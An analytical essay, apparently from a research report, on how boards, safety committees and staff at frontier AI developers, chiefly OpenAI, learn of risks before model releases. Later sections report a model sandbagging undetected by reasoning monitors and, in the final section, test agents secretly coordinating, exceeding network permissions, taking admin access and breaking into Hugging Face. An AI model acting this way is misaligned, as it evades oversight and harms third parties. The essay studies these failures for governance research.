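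The average score was 1.39, and 98% of respondents agreed that developers should assess risks before deployment, test for dangerous capabilities and commission outside audits of their models. Even if all 41 people who did not reply had disagreed, 54% of those invited would still have been in favour. But Schuett and colleagues chose experts they considered leading figures in the field, and acknowledge that they probably favoured people they already knew of. The abstract wording also made it easy to agree, because someone can support outside audits without accepting that an auditor should see a particular test result before launch.

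Support was weaker for telling outsiders about a model before its release.

| Developers should ... | Developers' staff | Academics | Civil society | All respondents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| notify a government body before deployment | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| notify affected parties before deployment | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.3 | 0.9 |
| notify other developers before deployment | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
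| allow other developers to scrutinise them | 1.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| give independent researchers access to deployed models | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.2 |

Developers' staff were the least keen on notifying governments and the most open to scrutiny by other developers. None of the differences in the table was statistically significant, so they could be due to chance.

The survey records opinions, and practice could be quite different. Respondents gave a board risk committee, a chief risk officer and an internal audit team average scores of 1.3 or 1.4, but Schuett and colleagues found no public sign that any of the developers had these at the time. Developers' staff agreed with the 50 statements more strongly on average than academics or civil society did. Staff support for a practice is therefore poor evidence that their employers follow it.

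### Whether staff trust the reporting channels

*Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, March 2024) reported on a study commissioned by the US government that described serious safety concerns among staff at leading developers. Later work has examined what staff do with such concerns.

*Call on AI companies publish your whistleblowing policies*, a campaign post, draws on interviews with current and former insiders at frontier developers. Many did not know, understand or trust their company's reporting system. One felt uncomfortable even asking about the procedures. Another expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". A rule against dismissing whistleblowers would do little to protect employees from subtler retaliation, such as being left out of meetings.

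Staff also suspected that reporting a concern would achieve nothing. The interviews therefore support Morrison and Milliken's explanation of silence. But people who agree to talk to a campaign group are more likely than their colleagues to distrust their employer, so the interviews cannot show how common these views are.

Staff at frontier developers may also have more to lose than the ethics staff in earlier studies. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* pointed out that OpenAI could dismiss most of its staff at will, and that those dismissed might lose large future payouts. The company's whistleblowing channels ran through its legal team, which would have to defend the company against the complaints it received.

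A larger survey is under way. AIWI, a non-profit that campaigns for employee protections in AI, developed it with Coventry University for staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. Its questions cover what concerns staff could raise, what stops them from speaking up, how companies evaluate concerns and which channels staff would use. AIWI plans to publish a report but does not appear to have done so.

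Anonymity makes the survey safer to answer but harder to interpret. Every question is optional, including the name of the employer, and AIWI does not intend to compare companies. If 40% of staff said they distrust their channels, that could mean moderate distrust everywhere, or deep distrust at two developers and almost none at the others. AIWI also has to exclude people who pose as employees. It promises to collect no metadata, but says elsewhere on the same page that it monitors metadata on how people complete the survey. Cautious employees who notice this might decide not to take part.

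Known whistleblowing cases are an even less representative sample. AIWI found that in six cases with named whistleblowers, each person had tried internal channels first and the company later made some kind of change. If managers had dealt with a concern properly, or the employee had given up, the case would probably not be on the list. In AIWI's *Anonymous Sources*, 16 of 30 selected anonymous disclosures between March 2025 and February 2026 concerned AI safety. AIWI counted more anonymous disclosures in that year than named cases in nearly a decade. Staff may have become more afraid to give their names, but there are also many more people working on AI and more journalists for them to talk to.

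Even reviewers with a developer's permission may not get frank answers from employees. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) warns that employees might worry about breaching confidentiality agreements, or about creating evidence that their employer knew of a danger and did nothing. People can also be less honest in groups when they share the rewards, and many employees own stock that may rise in value after a launch. The paper recommends anonymous surveys, private interviews and a clear explanation from managers of what staff may tell a reviewer.

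Developers could run such surveys themselves. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) singles out xAI's framework for mentioning employee surveys, but the example it quotes covers staff forecasts of AI progress, not whether staff feel able to object to a launch.

To measure how often employees keep safety concerns to themselves, researchers would need to ask a random sample of each developer's staff the same questions every year and compare the answers with the number of reports the company received. Suppose a survey indicated that 8% of a developer's 4,000 employees, or 320 people, had a serious safety concern that year, but the company logged only 40 reports. At most one in eight of these employees would have made a report of their own. Follow-up questions could show whether the others had settled the matter with a manager or kept quiet.

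### Who gets safety jobs

The best-documented route into safety work is MATS, a research fellowship in AI safety that had trained 446 fellows by 2026. Its mentors come from developers such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research, and the UK government's AI Security Institute. According to MATS, about 80% of its alumni work in AI safety or security, and around 10% have co-founded safety start-ups, including Apollo.

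Figures like these depend on which alumni respond. *Where do MATS alumni go?* describes a survey from the third quarter of 2025 with 123 respondents, and warns that the sample over-represents engaged and successful alumni. If 80% of the respondents had safety jobs but only half of the other 323 alumni did, the share among all 446 would be 58%.

MATS fits the network theories quite well. Fellows meet people from organisations that otherwise compete with or inspect one another, and a mentor who has supervised someone for 12 weeks can give a well-informed recommendation. Some alumni take jobs outside safety. In a 2024 survey, MATS listed two who worked at Anthropic on pretraining, the stage that gives a model most of its abilities. They could help safety researchers understand that work, or their move could just be a loss to safety research.

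MATS could also concentrate opportunity. Until the summer of 2026, each of its research streams reviewed its own applicants, so people already in the field helped to choose who entered it. MATS then introduced a central review. If the reviewers score all applicants on the same scale, researchers could compare the later careers of those who narrowly won a place with those of applicants who narrowly missed one. The two groups should be about equally able, so a large difference would show the value of the training and contacts.

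Employers seem willing to discuss hiring. In late 2025, MATS Research held 23 interviews with hiring managers, research leads and funders about the skills they needed. It describes the result as a set of impressions, not a quantitative study. A follow-up could ask each employer how it found its last ten hires.

There appears to be no published breakdown of frontier developers' safety staff by gender, nationality or university. *Enduring Disparities in the Workplace* (2025) cites a figure of 22% for women's share of the AI workforce, which could serve as a baseline. Two of the 17 people Ren and colleagues interviewed were women. A random group of 17 from a workforce that is 22% female would include two or fewer women about a quarter of the time, so a small safety team can look unbalanced even if its members don't tend to hire people like themselves.

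Job advertisements could provide a larger sample. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, trained a classifier to find AI development jobs in US advertisements from January 2010 to February 2026. Researchers could train a similar classifier to find safety jobs and track which skills and degrees employers require. This would miss jobs that developers fill by referral without advertising, which matter most for theories of closed hiring.

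### Ties between researchers and organisations

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) is the largest relevant study of research networks. Roytburg and Miller collected 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, used keywords and a language model to select 6,442 on AI safety or ethics, and mapped their co-authorship. Among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of collaborations were within safety or within ethics.

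Among authors who wrote only about safety or only about ethics, random pairing would put about half of all collaborations within a field. The observed share is well above that, but part of the gap comes from the method. Roytburg and Miller classified authors by the keywords in their papers, so two people who have written all their papers together must get the same label. Even so, the result suggests that the experience of ethics staff may be a poor guide to that of safety staff, because the two groups have few direct ties.

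The study also looked for brokers, meaning authors who link the two fields. The best-connected 1% of authors, about 46 people, were on 58.0% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers. Roytburg and Miller conclude that communication between the fields depends on a small elite, but the figure was still 52.9% when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random. Most of the concentration therefore comes from some authors having many collaborators, not from a special role in linking the two fields. Johnson and Sasson found a similar problem with Burt's index.

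Career moves are another way to trace ties. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) reports that safety-minded researchers who leave developers tend to go to Anthropic or new ventures, and argues that their later work will have little direct effect on OpenAI's models. These researchers may also be bridges, in Granovetter's sense, between their old and new workplaces, but a list of job moves does not show what they still discuss with former colleagues.

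No published dataset appears to link developers, outside evaluators and funders through careers, co-authorship and grants. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) offers a starting point, with a collection of safety papers from 35 organisations, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute. Researchers could add authors' job histories, training programmes and funding sources to see, for example, whether an evaluator's staff had mostly worked for the developers it tests, or whether one funder had supported people at both the evaluator and those developers.

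Public records would not show how people got their jobs or what they were allowed to see. To find out, developers would have to share confidential records with a trusted university. Researchers would need applicant and referral records to tell whether people were hired because they were trusted and skilled or because insiders kept jobs for their own group, which sociologists call opportunity hoarding. They would also need records of who later got committee seats and who had access to unredacted test results.

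The dataset would have to cover several developers and years. Suppose developers use referrals to fill 50% of jobs handling dangerous biological results, but only 30% of jobs writing public safety reports. Researchers would need records of about 90 hires of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level. One developer might take many years to hire that many people for such specialised work.

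## What boards and safety committees knew when models were released

Unlike surveys, disputes can sometimes show what a particular director knew on a particular day, because they lead former directors to speak publicly and bring executives into court. Nearly all the public cases concern OpenAI. Its board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, but he returned within days. Elon Musk, a co-founder who now runs a competitor, later sued the company, and witnesses at the 2026 trial testified about how its directors and committees had worked.

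### ChatGPT and GPT-4

In 2022, OpenAI's board governed the nonprofit that controlled the company, and it could dismiss the chief executive. But the directors had no advance notice of ChatGPT's launch on 30 November 2022 and learned about it on Twitter, according to Helen Toner, a director at the time. She gave this account on the podcast *The TED AI Show* in May 2024.

Altman said soon afterwards that he disagreed with Toner's recollection. He described ChatGPT as a low-key research preview of a model that had been available for about eight months, and said he had talked to the board about release plans. The two accounts are partly compatible, since directors could have discussed a general plan without being told that a chatbot would go online that week. Altman also said that nobody had expected what followed, so a manager could honestly have thought the launch too minor to mention. A board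 that is told only about major launches relies on someone else to judge which launches are major.

For GPT-4, the directors also relied on the Deployment Safety Board, through which OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest investor, jointly reviewed models before deployment. In *The Optimist* (2025), the journalist Keach Hagey writes that Altman told the directors in the winter of 2022 that the joint board had approved three somewhat controversial enhancements to GPT-4. Toner asked for the documents and found that it had approved only one.

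Around the same time, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 in India without the joint board's approval. In Hagey's account, OpenAI's independent directors learned of the test from an employee who stopped one of them in the hallway after a six-hour board meeting where nobody had mentioned it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described the test to the *New York Times* in June 2024. Microsoft first denied that the test had used an OpenAI model, then confirmed that its Bing search engine had mixed in some results from an early version of GPT-4 and that the joint board had not reviewed this beforehand.

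Microsoft ran the test, so it is not evidence that OpenAI's own managers ignored the joint board. The directors complained that they heard about the breach by accident. Structural secrecy could explain this, because the news may have stayed with the staff who dealt with Microsoft, but deliberate concealment would have looked the same to the directors.

### What witnesses said under oath

Rosie Campbell, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, testified at Musk's trial about a model and the Deployment Safety Board. According to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, she did not think the model itself presented a huge risk, but she wanted OpenAI to set strong precedents before the technology became more powerful, with safety processes that people followed reliably. Her concern is close to Vaughan's point about the normalisation of deviance.

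Musk's lawyer contended that Altman had released a later model, GPT-4 Turbo, without a safety review and had falsely told others that it did not need one. Hagey gives a similar account, in which the company's top lawyer denied giving the advice that Altman attributed to the legal department. The local news site Piedmont Exedra reported that Musk's lawyer, at the trial, asked David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, to assume that the contention was true. Schizer replied that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. Musk's side was paying Schizer $1,500 an hour, and his answer is not evidence that the contention was true, because he was asked to assume it.

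The jury also watched a recorded deposition by Tasha McCauley, a director who had voted to dismiss Altman. She said the board "had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us", and listed complaints from senior staff, resistance to oversight and lies among its concerns. She described a general loss of trust, so her testimony supports Toner's overall account more than it confirms any one incident.

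When Musk's lawyer asked Altman whether people he had done business with had called him deceptive and a liar, Altman testified that he had heard people say that, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. The jury found for OpenAI, and Musk plans to appeal, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026). Musk's case was that OpenAI had abandoned its charitable mission to enrich insiders, so the verdict does not settle what Altman told directors about particular models.

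### The dismissal and the review

By November 2023, Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and one of its directors, had reportedly compiled 20 examples of Altman misleading executives, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. The board used its formal authority to dismiss Altman. About 95% of the staff then signed a letter demanding that the directors resign and reinstate him, and he came back.

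In Aghion and Tirole's model, an informed superior who overrules a subordinate gets her way, so the model does not cover this outcome. OpenAI's directors had the legal power to act and believed they knew enough to do so, but they could not run the company without its staff. More information might have helped the directors if they had shared it with staff, who might have reacted differently if they had known the board's reasons.

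The law firm WilmerHale then investigated for OpenAI and found in March 2024 that the directors had acted within their discretion but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". Altman rejoined the board. OpenAI published a summary of the findings but not the full report. In May 2024, when Toner gave her account of the ChatGPT launch, the board's new chair, Bret Taylor, replied that the review had found that concerns about product safety or security were not behind the dismissal.

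Both findings could be right even if the directors were poorly informed about releases. A board can have good reason to distrust a chief executive without having to dismiss him, and it can lose trust for reasons unrelated to any one product. The investigation may also have missed some of what staff knew. Transformer cites a *Washington Post* report that employees had no confidential way to share information with the investigators. If so, a junior employee who had seen someone skip a safety review would have had to report it openly, after Altman had returned as chief executive.

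Campbell had a different concern about the board that followed. She testified that its new members did not have "the same kind of safety experience" as the directors they replaced. Directors without that experience may not recognize worrying test results, even when they receive the full set.

### Less time for testing

In July 2024 the *Washington Post* reported that OpenAI employees had complained about the launch of GPT-4o that May. They said the company had squeezed its tests for catastrophic risks into one week to meet the launch date, and had planned the launch party before anyone knew whether the model was safe. A spokesperson replied that OpenAI had not cut corners on safety, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

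The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that staff and outside testers had only days to test some of OpenAI's newest models, whereas one tester had six months to test GPT-4. Testers found some of GPT-4's dangerous abilities only after two months of testing. OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests more efficient and that it had tested its models thoroughly for catastrophic risks.

OpenAI's answer is reasonable for automated tests, because a developer can run a thousand copies in parallel and get in one day what used to take months. But automation helps less when people have to get to know a model before they can think of new ways to make it misbehave. If an ability takes two months of such work to find, a week of familiar tests will probably miss it, however many copies are run.

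Short deadlines have continued since then. The UK AI Security Institute tested whether GPT-6 Astra's abilities could help the model evade monitoring, but OpenAI wrote in the system card that testing time was limited. The institute could not complete its tests of the model working as an agent, although OpenAI had delayed the release by several weeks.

Neither newspaper established what OpenAI's directors knew about the test schedules. To learn about the schedules, directors would have to ask how long staff had tested the model, whether they had tested the final version, and which tests they had dropped for lack of time. Directors could not learn this from the scores, because a low score after a week of testing looks the same on a summary page as one after six months.

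### The Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, 15 days before its board created a Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI (2024) named Altman as one of the directors leading the committee, which could only make recommendations to the full board. Altman was therefore helping to oversee the safety of releases he was responsible for as chief executive.

Sam Altman left OpenAI's safety committee in September 2024. *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board* (Morris) interprets his departure as a response to concerns about conflicts of interest. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair, and the committee gained the power to delay a release. Four days after releasing a preview of its o1 model, OpenAI also announced that the committee and the board had reviewed the model's safety assessment, but it did not say whether they had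 done so before the release.

The committee's position became firmer in October 2025, when the attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed OpenAI to restructure as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control, and the SSC remained one of its committees. OpenAI made 20 commitments in return, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a group of critics from the advocacy organisations Encode and Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only its mission, not the financial interests of shareholders. The SSC can require safeguards, including halting a release, and has a contractual right to approve company actions on safety.

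OpenAI has not published the contract, so outsiders cannot tell whether every major release needs the SSC's consent or whether releases go ahead unless the committee stops them. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework does not clarify this because it dates from April 2025, before the agreements.

The agreements also let Kolter, who sits only on the foundation's board, observe all meetings of the company's board and see the information it receives about AI safety decisions. This access does not help if executives have not told the company's board about a problem, which the former directors said happened in 2022.

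The SSC is less separate from the company than its place in the foundation suggests. OpenAI's *Our structure* says that every foundation director except Kolter would also join the company's board, to avoid fragmented governance. Directors on both boards have to weigh the company's commercial success while also overseeing its safety. OpenAI promised that within a year a second director would serve only on the foundation's board.

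### Two formal delays

The first public evidence of how the SSC had used its powers came from the trial. In November 2025, Kolter would not tell the Associated Press whether the committee had ever halted a release or required changes to one, citing the confidentiality of its proceedings. He also said in the interview that the agreements largely confirmed authority the committee already had (O'Brien, 2025, *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*).

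Six months later, on 12 May 2026, Kolter testified that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models", according to the trial transcript quoted in Not For Private Gain. He added that on many other occasions the committee had delayed a model by asking questions or requesting more data before its final review. He said that nobody had pushed back.

If his testimony is accurate, the SSC has not simply approved whatever executives proposed. The requests for data may be stronger evidence of this than the two formal delays, because they suggest that members read the briefings closely enough to notice missing information and that a launch could wait until they had it. But the requests could also mean that executives repeatedly gave the committee too little information to make a decision.

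Kolter's testimony does not show how often the SSC intervenes, because OpenAI has not published how many models it has reviewed. Two formal delays would be 20% of cases if the SSC had reviewed ten models, but 5% if it had reviewed 40. It is also not public which models the SSC delayed, for how long, or what it had learned about them. As Aghion and Tirole warned, a count of refusals also leaves out the plans that executives never put forward.

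The committee may also lack staff of its own to check what it is told, in which case it has to get almost all its evidence from the executives it supervises. Its members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the foundation employed anyone to help them oversee the company. Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and described the foundation as a grantmaking organisation.

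In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the SSC. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and has since evaluated frontier models for the US government. He is a non-voting observer on the company's board, so his appointment appears to fulfil the promise of a second director who serves only the foundation. He remains a government adviser but will recuse himself from all OpenAI matters and all model evaluations.

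Christiano can probably read a technical report more critically than most directors, and he knows people at both OpenAI and its evaluators, which makes him a broker in Burt's sense. He is also unusually worried about AI. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% in the next year and 15% in the next three years, though he stressed that these figures were subjective. He wrote that he was neither endorsing nor criticising OpenAI's safety practices by joining, and that outsiders should judge developers by behaviour and results they can verify.

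### The release of GPT-6 Astra

Christiano published his statement on 9 September 2026, six days after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. The public record of the weeks before that release is fuller than for any other OpenAI release, but it shows much more about what OpenAI found and did than about who made each decision.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Decision-maker named by OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 6 August | OpenAI concludes that it cannot rule out "Critical" cyber capability | None |
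| 7 August | It announces this and pauses work on Astra that does not meet stricter security rules | None |
| 28 August | It restarts a large training run for future versions of Astra | None |
| 1 September | It announces that Astra is at the Critical threshold and that its safeguards are sufficient for release | None |
| 3 September | It releases Astra | Company leadership, on the recommendation of the Safety Advisory Group |

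OpenAI reached its conclusion about Astra after a few days of internal tests and expert assessments. It published *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) the next day, so the public heard about the warning unusually early. The company tightened security without waiting for proof that Astra had reached the threshold, unlike the managers of the Challenger launch, who went ahead when engineers could not prove that it was unsafe.

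OpenAI was already working more slowly by then. It had paused some frontier training for two weeks after its models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July. A spokesperson told Fortune that Astra was late because everything had stopped after that incident and the company had then taken extra time to make the launch safe (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features*). The accident may therefore explain part of the delay, and the safety review the rest. Staff also spoke publicly about the slowdown, including Michael Dalton, who told a security conference that OpenAI was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security" (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*).

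OpenAI released Astra two days after the Critical finding was announced. It had treated the model as possibly Critical for four weeks and had used the time to strengthen and test its safeguards, so the decision was less hurried than those dates suggest. Outsiders, however, had only two days to object to the release knowing that the model was at the threshold.

OpenAI's leaders had some unfavorable test results when they released Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of release, reports that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor. When testers told it to do badly on purpose, it could do so without its monitors noticing. In one test, a monitor that read the model's written reasoning caught it less than 11% of the time, compared with nearly 100% for the earlier model. The system card concludes that if Astra tried to hide its abilities in this way, OpenAI probably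 could not detect it reliably. It also reports that Astra respected security limits better than its predecessor did, so a director who saw only one of these findings would have had a misleading view of the model.

On 9 September, after the launch, OpenAI expanded the card's explanation of the limits of its alignment tests, and noted that observing no failures did not establish that the model was reliable in other settings. It is not public whether the people who approved the release had read a similar warning beforehand.

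### What the SSC did about Astra

OpenAI's account of the approval names the Safety Advisory Group and the company's leadership, but not the SSC. An internal report on safeguards informed the group's recommendation and then what the system card calls "OpenAI leadership's determination" that the safeguards were sufficient. The company's statements of 7 August, 1 September and 3 September do not mention the SSC.

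The committee may still have been closely involved. Kolter's testimony implies that it normally carries out a final review, and it would be surprising if it had skipped this for the first model at the Critical threshold. It could have asked for some of the new safeguards itself, or it could have received a briefing on 2 September and raised no objection. OpenAI's public statements are compatible with either.

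The difference matters because the committee probably had a lot to review in little time. Suppose it had four members who could each spare one day a week. From 6 August to 3 September, they would have had a total of 16 working days to examine the model's hacking ability, its behaviour, the new monitoring and the security of the training systems. They could have questioned at least some of this if they had the full reports from the start, but if they had only a single briefing at the end, they could have done little more than decide whether they trusted the people giving it.

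The committee also had no settled standard to apply. OpenAI had announced on 18 August that it would revise its Preparedness Framework, but Not For Private Gain pointed out shortly before the release that the company had designated Astra as Critical without first making that update. Meanwhile, the executives who wanted to release Astra were also working out which safeguards a Critical model needed, and the SSC would have had to judge their answer without an existing written standard to compare it with.

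For this reason, Astra is weaker evidence against Meyer and Rowan than it first appears. OpenAI lost several weeks, which is hard to reconcile with a safety process that exists only for show. But nothing public shows that a safety committee caused the delay. Executives could have ordered it after the Hugging Face incident, and the committees could have approved it only afterward.

### Authority, information and the decisions nobody hears about

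The India test is the clearest example of a board unable to use its formal authority because it lacked information. The directors could have demanded that Microsoft stop, or asked Altman to explain, but they did not know about the test. Earlier notice of ChatGPT might have changed nothing, because the underlying model was already on sale and directors who expected a minor research preview would have had little reason to object.

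The SSC's delays support the same claim as an opposite case. Once its members could insist on more data before a final review, they could delay a model just by asking questions. This power probably made executives answer promptly, so the committee's authority also helped it get information. The dismissal of Altman is the exception, because the directors had both information and authority and still lost. They needed the staff to accept a new leader without much explanation, which postponing a model would not have required.

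These cases are not a fair sample of release decisions. Former directors described the events of 2022 because they had fallen out with Altman, employees complained to newspapers about tests they thought too short, and Kolter disclosed the two delays only when he had to testify. A director who received a clear report, asked good questions and approved a safe release would have had no reason to discuss it publicly.

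Outsiders can greatly overestimate how often release decisions are disputed if disputes are more likely to become public. Suppose a developer makes 100 release decisions, of which ten cause a serious internal dispute. If half of the disputed decisions become public but only 2% of the others do, outsiders will hear of about five disputes and two uneventful releases. Judging from these cases, they would conclude that roughly three quarters of decisions are disputed, when the true share is one in ten.

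Companies' own accounts have the opposite bias. OpenAI chose to describe the weeks before Astra's release, when it slowed down and spent money on safety, but it has published nothing comparable about the two models that the SSC delayed. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to disclose when and how the committee has used its powers, and how the company kept the committee informed of safety incidents. The dates when members received each set of test results would be especially useful, because they would show whether the committee could still have changed the release decision.

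## How warnings travelled inside OpenAI before the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. On 20 July, a week after the intrusion ended, OpenAI discovered that its models were responsible.

Some OpenAI staff had seen related behaviour more than six weeks before the breach. What happened to their observations is evidence of how information moves well below the board, among staff who decide whether to stop a test rather than whether to release a model. The main source is the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August. It often gives the time of the models' actions to the minute, but it gives much less detail about the staff and doesn't name them or quote their messages. An outside investigation by METR (2026) focused mostly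 on 7 to 13 July, so it does not check OpenAI's account of the earlier warnings.

### What staff knew between May and July

In May, AI agents in OpenAI's training runs began leaving notes for one another in Artifactory, an internal store of software packages, although the company meant them to work separately. By 26 May, some had also broken the rules by accessing the internet. Around that date, an internal team saw an agent using Artifactory to share notes and noticed some of the internet access.

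OpenAI has not named the team or said whom it told, if anyone. The team's members could presumably have stopped the experiment if they were running it, but if they found the activity in someone else's logs, they would have had to persuade the people in charge of the run. They may also have seen only a small part of the problem. The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* reports that Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher, later found evidence that the agents had used two Hugging Face accounts to send oddly formatted files to the site as early as 13 May.

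On 27 June, a security tool alerted staff to a port sweep, a systematic search for open network connections, inside the research environment. Responders traced it to ExploitGym, a test of whether models can exploit software flaws. They found that agents were using Artifactory to post messages and to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to stop.

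These responders knew more than was in the alert, but probably not everything. Agents had obtained administrator access to Artifactory the evening before, and OpenAI mentions no responder finding evidence of this until 5 July. OpenAI writes that the on-call staff "advised" against stopping, so someone else may have made the final decision. It has not said publicly why the staff gave this advice, who received it, or whether the staff knew what the other team had seen in May. 27 June was also a Saturday, so fewer specialists were presumably around to tell them whether such behaviour was normal.

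Late on 4 July, the agents' heavy use of Artifactory caused an outage. Responders discovered the administrator-level break-in, took the service offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and rebuilt the service with tighter controls. This wiped the message board as a side effect. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company believed it had fixed the problem. Cybersecurity evaluations resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet within minutes of midnight UTC.

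At least two groups at OpenAI had seen the message board by this point, but the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know that it existed or why communication between agents mattered. These leaders were well placed to keep the evaluations closed for longer, but OpenAI has not disclosed who approved the restart or what that person had read.

On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face announced the breach, OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. On 19 July another security alert led OpenAI's responders back to ExploitGym, and about five and a half hours after the alert they began stopping the active runs. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them because of the attack. Staff connected the two investigations only after that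 confirmation.

### Split signals, gradual acceptance or an unclear alarm

Structural secrecy explains the events of early July well. The same behaviour appeared to one team as agents breaking rules, to on-call staff as suspicious network traffic, and to the July responders as a broken service. OpenAI concluded that such behaviour does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident, and that recognising it can take several specialist teams. A security engineer could repair Artifactory competently without asking why agents had been cooperating.

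Some of the best evidence was in the agents' written reasoning, where they described what they were doing, often quite openly, but no human read it. OpenAI had automated monitors that read such reasoning in many training runs and in most internal coding work, but it acknowledges in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that they did not cover these evaluations.

Structural secrecy is a weaker explanation of the decision on 27 June. The responders had already connected the port sweep, the message board and the evaluation, and the advice was still to carry on. Knowing about the May observations might have changed their minds, but even without that knowledge they could see that agents were communicating outside their own runs.

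There are some signs of the normalisation of deviance, in which staff gradually come to accept such behaviour. Cheating on tasks is common enough in AI training that OpenAI describes combating it as a constant effort, and the company says it sometimes wants a model to find shortcuts. The quick repair in July also resembles NASA's treatment of the O-rings, in that staff fixed the fault they had found and went back to work.

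But normalisation requires people to see an anomaly repeatedly and lower their standards, and nothing published shows that the same people saw the behaviour in May, June and July. The response also became stricter over those weeks, from no known action to advice to continue and then to a shutdown of the service. Records of earlier alerts would help to settle the question. Normalisation would be a much more convincing explanation if they showed that on-call staff spent a long time investigating the first few cases of agents probing the network and little time on later ones.

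The alert may have been unclear, because ExploitGym asks agents to attack software and a port sweep during the test could look like an agent doing its job. Suppose that agents escape in 1 of every 100 hacking tests, and that an alert like this occurs in 90% of tests with an escape and 10% of tests without one. Only about one alert in 12 would then indicate an escape, so a responder who thought a particular alert was harmless would usually be right.

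Even so, a responder should not necessarily let the test continue. On the same figures, stopping is worthwhile if an escape would do more than 12 times as much damage as a pause, assuming the pause would prevent it. A delayed evaluation wastes some staff time and computing, while a break-in at another company can easily do far more than 12 times as much damage. The responders also had better evidence than an alert alone, because they had found the message board. In May, the team saw agents access the internet, which OpenAI had prohibited, so the agents were clearly breaking the rules, though it was unclear how much this mattered.

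Ambiguity and split signals therefore explain more of the public record than normalisation does, and they probably made each other worse. An alert that looks like ordinary test behaviour to one team could alarm a team that already knows agents have been getting onto the internet.

Months before the Hugging Face breach, two OpenAI employees emailed senior executives to say that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing, according to *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security*, a *New York Times* story republished by DT Next. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. The employees said that no new security measures followed. An OpenAI spokesperson told the *Times* that the company took such concerns seriously and had internal channels for them.

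The emails were about monitoring in general, and nothing suggests that they mentioned the message board. They are still evidence against a purely structural account, because executives received the information and prioritized the schedule. The reply may also have affected what staff reported later, since Morrison and Milliken would expect employees who heard about it to be less willing to raise the next problem. It is not known whether anyone on the May team or the June rota had heard about it.

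### Judging the decision afterwards

Hindsight bias may make the decision of 27 June look worse now than it did that Saturday, because anyone reading the timeline already knows which alert mattered. The on-call staff had other alerts to deal with, and there was no known case of AI agents breaking into another company in this way.

OpenAI wrote in the technical report that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In a blog post published the same day, it used "should" instead of "could", which is closer to admitting a mistake. Neither document specifies which signals OpenAI meant or what the response should have been.

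OpenAI also says that its current monitoring system would have caught the activity and alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. But the company had used lessons from the incident to make its monitors better at finding this kind of behaviour. If the current system includes those improvements, its success on this incident is a poor guide to how well it would detect new kinds of misbehaviour.

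A fairer test of the June decision would be to give experienced responders from outside OpenAI the evidence available on 27 June, mixed with other alerts from that month, without telling them what happened next. If most of them let the evaluation run, the problem was probably the information or the rules that on-call staff had to work with. If most stopped it, the explanation would have to include something particular to OpenAI, such as pressure to finish tests.

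Stopping the run that day might not have prevented the breach. OpenAI interrupted the agents' access on 5 July, but they found another way out soon after evaluations resumed. The research model mainly responsible had also been trained while the original message board was available, and cancelling one evaluation would not have undone that training. Stopping earlier would have helped mainly by giving staff two weeks before the break-in to find out what the agents were doing, and only if someone had used the time for that.

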